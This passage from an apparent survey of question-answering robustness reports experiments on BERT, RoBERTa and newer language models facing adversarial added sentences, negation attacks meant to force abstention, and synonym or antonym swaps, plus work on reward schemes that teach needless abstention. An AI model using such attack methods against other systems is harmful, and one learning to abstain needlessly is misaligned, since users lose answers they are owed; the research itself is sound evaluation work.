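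The table shows results for BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0, in percent.

| Training | Successful attacks | F1, answerable questions | F1, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Data augmentation | 18.9 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Adversarial training | 28.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Data augmentation lowered the score on answerable questions by 4.9 points and raised it on unanswerable ones by 4.7. The last column shows almost no change because the two kinds of question are about equally common in the test data. The model most likely lost points on answerable questions because it abstained more often on ones it could have answered.

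Abstaining more often would also lower the attack's success rate, so part of that improvement may not reflect better reading. Abstention is unlikely to explain all of it, because the success rate fell by 36 points while F1 on answerable questions fell by only five. The defences also worked against names from a separate collection that the models had not seen in training. Attacks using those names succeeded on 51.7% of questions after standard training, 20.7% after data augmentation and 23.8% after adversarial training.

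The effect on answerable questions varied between datasets. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, data augmentation cut successful attacks on the smaller BERT from 37.3% to 20.8%, and F1 on answerable questions rose slightly, from 53.1 to 53.6. Adversarial training lowered that score from 53.1 to 50.4.

Welbl and colleagues also tested whether data augmentation makes a model use more of the question. They trained BERT on passages that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single date for a "when" question, so the model could find the answer using only the word "when". They then tested it on passages with several candidates. For questions about numbers, F1 was 48.0 after standard training and 58.9 with data augmentation, compared with 80.5 for a model trained on passages with several candidates. For people and dates, augmentation likewise closed about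 a quarter to a third of the gap.

### From altered questions to added sentences

The result most directly relevant to the two tests comes from Welbl and colleagues, who evaluated BERT-large, trained with and without data augmentation, on AddSent and AddOneSent. Neither model was trained on added sentences.

| Training | AddSent, EM | AddSent, F1 | AddOneSent, EM | AddOneSent, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
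| Standard | 61.3 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| Data augmentation | 64.0 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 76.5 |

F1 rose by 4.3 points on AddSent and 1.6 on AddOneSent. (The preprint by Welbl and colleagues gives the AddSent gain as 3.7 in its text, but its table has the same scores as the published version.) Exact match barely changed on AddOneSent, so the evidence for a gain there is weak.

Some transfer makes sense because the two edits create the same kind of mismatch. One altered question names Tuvalu when the passage discusses the United States, and one AddSent sentence names NBC when the question is about ABC. A model that learns to detect mismatched names from altered questions can do the same with added sentences. The gain is small compared with the 36 points that BiDAF gained from retraining on AddSent itself, but most of those 36 points disappeared when the attack changed slightly.

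The two models in this table scored 81.4 and 82.1 on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions, against 76.5 for those in the table of defences. They evidently come from different training runs, so the five-point loss on answerable questions may not apply to them. The experiment also doesn't show that training on deleted evidence would help against added sentences. Chaturvedi and colleagues did not run AddSent on the models that had learned to answer "unknown" through intervention-based training, and deleting a rationale often leaves no mismatched name for a model to detect.

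### Does practice at abstaining help?

SQuAD 2.0 contains tens of thousands of questions that conflict with their passages in small ways. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on these questions protects a model against added sentences in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a variant of BERT trained to predict whole spans, on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0. They then added an AddOneSent-style sentence to passages with answerable questions. The table gives F1 before and after the attack.

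| Model | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0, free to abstain | SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 58.9 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

Under attack, models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did worse than models trained on SQuAD 1.1 when allowed to abstain, but better when forced to answer. The researchers forced an answer by ignoring the "unanswerable" option and taking the model's best span.

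The individual answers explain this. When RoBERTa had trained on SQuAD 1.1, the attack turned 24.5% of all questions from right to wrong. After training on SQuAD 2.0, only 8.0% went from right to wrong, but another 20.5% went from a right answer to an abstention. The added sentence led the model to a wrong answer less often, but the model often abstained instead of answering correctly. On the questions where the SQuAD 2.0 models abstained under attack, their second choice scored between 42.5 and 47.6 F1, close to the 46.1 to 50.3 F1 that the SQuAD 1.1 models' first choice scored on the same questions.

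The models gained 4.6 to 7.2 points in the forced condition because they ranked possible answers better. Longer training in general is unlikely to explain the gain, since scores on intact passages were almost identical. But a developer can benefit from it only if they know in advance that every question has an answer, because a model that must always answer would get every unanswerable question wrong.

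An unnecessary abstention may still be better than a wrong answer. Training RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0 avoided 16.5 wrong answers and added 20.5 abstentions per 100 questions, counting only the replies that the attack changed. That is worthwhile if an abstention does less than about 80% of the harm of a wrong answer.

The improvement largely carried over to five other datasets. When the models were again forced to answer, average F1 under attack was 39.3 after training on SQuAD 1.1 and 42.3 after training on SQuAD 2.0. F1 fell only on HotpotQA, from 46.1 to 43.2, because SpanBERT did worse there while the other two models improved.

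The added sentences were rougher than Jia and Liang's. Tran and colleagues checked 100 of them and found 31 meaningless, including "The unkind of company of macedonian telecommunications company is geelong." A model can probably ignore such a sentence more easily than a fluent one, though every model faced the same attack.

Another attack was meant to make models abstain. It adds a sentence to the passage that restates the question with "not" before the first adjective and supplies a fake answer. For a question about which choice is typically left independent, the added sentence says that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent." The original passage still answers the question. F1 fell by 57 to 61 points for all three models trained on SQuAD 2.0, and the models switched from a right answer to abstaining on 38% to 45% of questions.

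Tran and colleagues suggest that these models find the sentence most like the question and decide from that sentence alone whether the question has an answer. Training on SQuAD 2.0 would encourage this, because most of its unanswerable questions conflict with something in the passage. The negated sentence adds such a conflict without removing the answer. But Tran and colleagues report the attack only for models trained on SQuAD 2.0, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from that training.

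### The geometry of a trade-off

Work on image classification gives a reason to expect that training for one test will hurt performance on the other. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described the same two failures in image classifiers and called undersensitivity "excessive invariance".

They demonstrated excessive invariance with points on two spheres, of radius 1 and radius 10, in a space of 100 dimensions. A network learned to tell which sphere a point was on with 100% accuracy. But by choosing the right direction, the researchers could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. The network had achieved a perfect test score without learning to classify points by radius, the property that defined the task. They traced this to standard training, which rewards a network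 for finding features that predict the labels but doesn't require it to use every feature that matters.

That experiment shows that accurate models can be too invariant. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) argues that a common method of making models less sensitive to small changes causes this failure. The method requires a model to give every input within some distance of a training example the same prediction as that example, but inputs within that distance can differ in meaning.

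Suppose the inputs are points on a map, and the correct label is "east" or "west" depending on which side of a north–south river a point lies. A training example lies 1 km east of the river. A point 3 km north of the example is still "east", but a point 2 km west of the example is "west".

- If the model must keep its prediction within 0.9 km, the requirement is correct everywhere, but it doesn't cover the point 3 km north. The model may wrongly change its prediction there, which is oversensitivity.
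- If the model must keep its prediction within 3 km, the requirement covers that point, but it also covers the point 2 km west. The model must then wrongly answer "east" there, which is undersensitivity.

No radius fixes both errors, because the harmless move is longer than the harmful one. Measuring only the distance east or west would work much better. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a measure that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as solving the task. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new input by finding its nearest labelled example.

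Researchers tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by altering images until people read a different digit. One model came with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly after any change within a fixed limit. The proof assumed that such changes never alter the digit. The model agreed with people on 63% of 100 images that a program altered within that limit, and on 12% of 50 images that a researcher altered by hand. Models trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but robust models still did worse than an ordinary one.

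### What carries over to text

In text, too, the distance between two passages doesn't measure how much their meanings differ, which was the objection to certificates that count edits. Adding the seven words "Brian goes to a gym after work" to the Alan story leaves the answer unchanged, while adding the one word "almost" to the football report changes it.

Whether the other assumptions hold depends on the training method. Randomized smoothing comes close to the image setting because its guarantee covers every edit within a given number of words. Retraining on AddSent differs from that setting because it trains the model to keep its answer only for selected edits, of any length, that should leave the answer unchanged. The theory does not imply that this retraining must make a model undersensitive, although a model could still learn to ignore all added text.

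Another difference is that Tramèr and colleagues exclude altered images that no longer show any digit, whereas deleting a rationale often leaves a question with no answer, the textual equivalent of such an image. Their argument covers these deletions only if "unknown", the answer a model gives when it abstains, counts as a label like any other.

Chen and colleagues looked for the trade-off in text, using natural language inference rather than reading comprehension. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives. A2T trains on synonym swaps found by an attack. SAFER randomly replaces words during training with others that have similar vectors, and aims to guarantee robustness. The researchers' own method, balanced adversarial training, uses both synonym and antonym swaps. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

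| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER showed the predicted trade-off, gaining a lot on synonyms but losing 6 to 11 points on antonyms. A2T gained less on synonyms and changed the antonym results by only about a point, so the harm depends on the training method.

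SAFER's source of synonyms may explain part of this result. In these experiments, a word's "synonyms" were its nearest neighbours in GloVe, above a minimum similarity. Jia and Liang used such neighbours to change a question's meaning, so training a model to treat them as equivalent could teach it to ignore real differences in meaning.

Balanced training avoids this by adding a second demand to the usual objective:

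α · d(x, synonym version) + β · max(0, m − d(x, antonym version))

Here d is the distance between two inputs inside the model, and α and β are the weights of the two parts. The first part pulls the synonym version toward the original. The second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least m from the original. If m is 1 and the antonym version is at distance 0.3, the second part is 0.7β, and at any distance of 1 or more it is zero.

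The version in the table is a close variant that uses the same pairs. It lowered both success rates without meaningfully reducing accuracy on ordinary examples, and BERT's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.7%. Its gain on synonyms was less than half of SAFER's. So a model can improve on both tests at once, though by less than with a method that targets only one.

### Language models trained on both sides

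The question now matters in practice for large language models that answer from search results. Training such a model only to withstand distraction can make it answer too readily. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) makes this objection to earlier work on robustness, which forces the model to answer no matter what the search returns.

Training can just as easily produce the opposite error, needless abstention. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) calls this a predictable failure of its own method, which rewards a model for abstaining when the evidence is insufficient and for answering correctly when it is sufficient. Answering is therefore rewarded only if the evidence is sufficient and the answer is also correct. Suppose a model sees a 60% chance that the evidence is sufficient and would then answer correctly half the time. Answering earns the reward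 with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and abstaining with probability 0.4, so the model learns to abstain even though the evidence is probably sufficient.

Intervention-based training had a similar side effect on XLNet-large. To offset the side effects of training on missing evidence, *Cross-Agent Learning Signals* trains on insertions, adding irrelevant or weakly related text to sufficient evidence and still rewarding the correct answer.

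*GRACE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs, on a balanced mix of two kinds of example. Some contexts keep the passages that support the answer. In others, the same number of distracting passages replace them, so the model can't detect missing evidence from the length. This design avoids the sort of cue that Chaturvedi and colleagues left when they ended a passage with a stray "park."

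For questions that need several facts, *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-3B on the point where the evidence becomes complete. In the question about the Lewiston Maineiacs, the model should abstain when it has only the paragraph that names their arena, and answer once the paragraph with the arena's capacity is added. The training compares the model's tendency to answer with its tendency to abstain at neighbouring stages. The question stays the same and the evidence grows by one step, so the training directly teaches the model to respond to the missing fact.

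*Sieve and Sage* uses a small classifier, separate from the language model, to examine the retrieved text first and distinguish distracting evidence from missing evidence. The system can then, for example, filter out distracting text or search again for missing evidence. This avoids training one model to be both harder to distract and quicker to abstain.

General training alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, improved accuracy and the detection of unanswerable questions, but not when the context left out necessary information. That case is the closest to a deletion test.

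### Measuring both responses in one model

The choice of distractor matters both for how well models answer questions and for how often they correctly refuse. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested the same models on legal questions with the supporting passage present and with it removed. With the passage present, random distractors lowered scores by only two to three points, and 64.0% of answers were still fully supported, correct and complete. When only random passages remained, models correctly refused 95.0% of the time.

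Random passages make both tests easy. When a search method picked passages on the question's topic instead, correct refusals fell to between 73.8% and 76.8%. A model that looks reliable with random text may only be detecting whether the text is on topic, which is a much weaker skill than detecting whether it contains the answer.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, exact match on the questions that the models chose to answer was 56.9% when all five passages were supporting and 54.9% when related distractors replaced two of them. If a model answers 80 questions without distractors and 60 with them, and gets 55% right each time, exact match on answered questions stays the same, but the number of correct answers falls from 44 to 33. Tran and colleagues found losses of this kind when they counted abstentions separately, and a study that reports accuracy only on answered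 questions would miss them.
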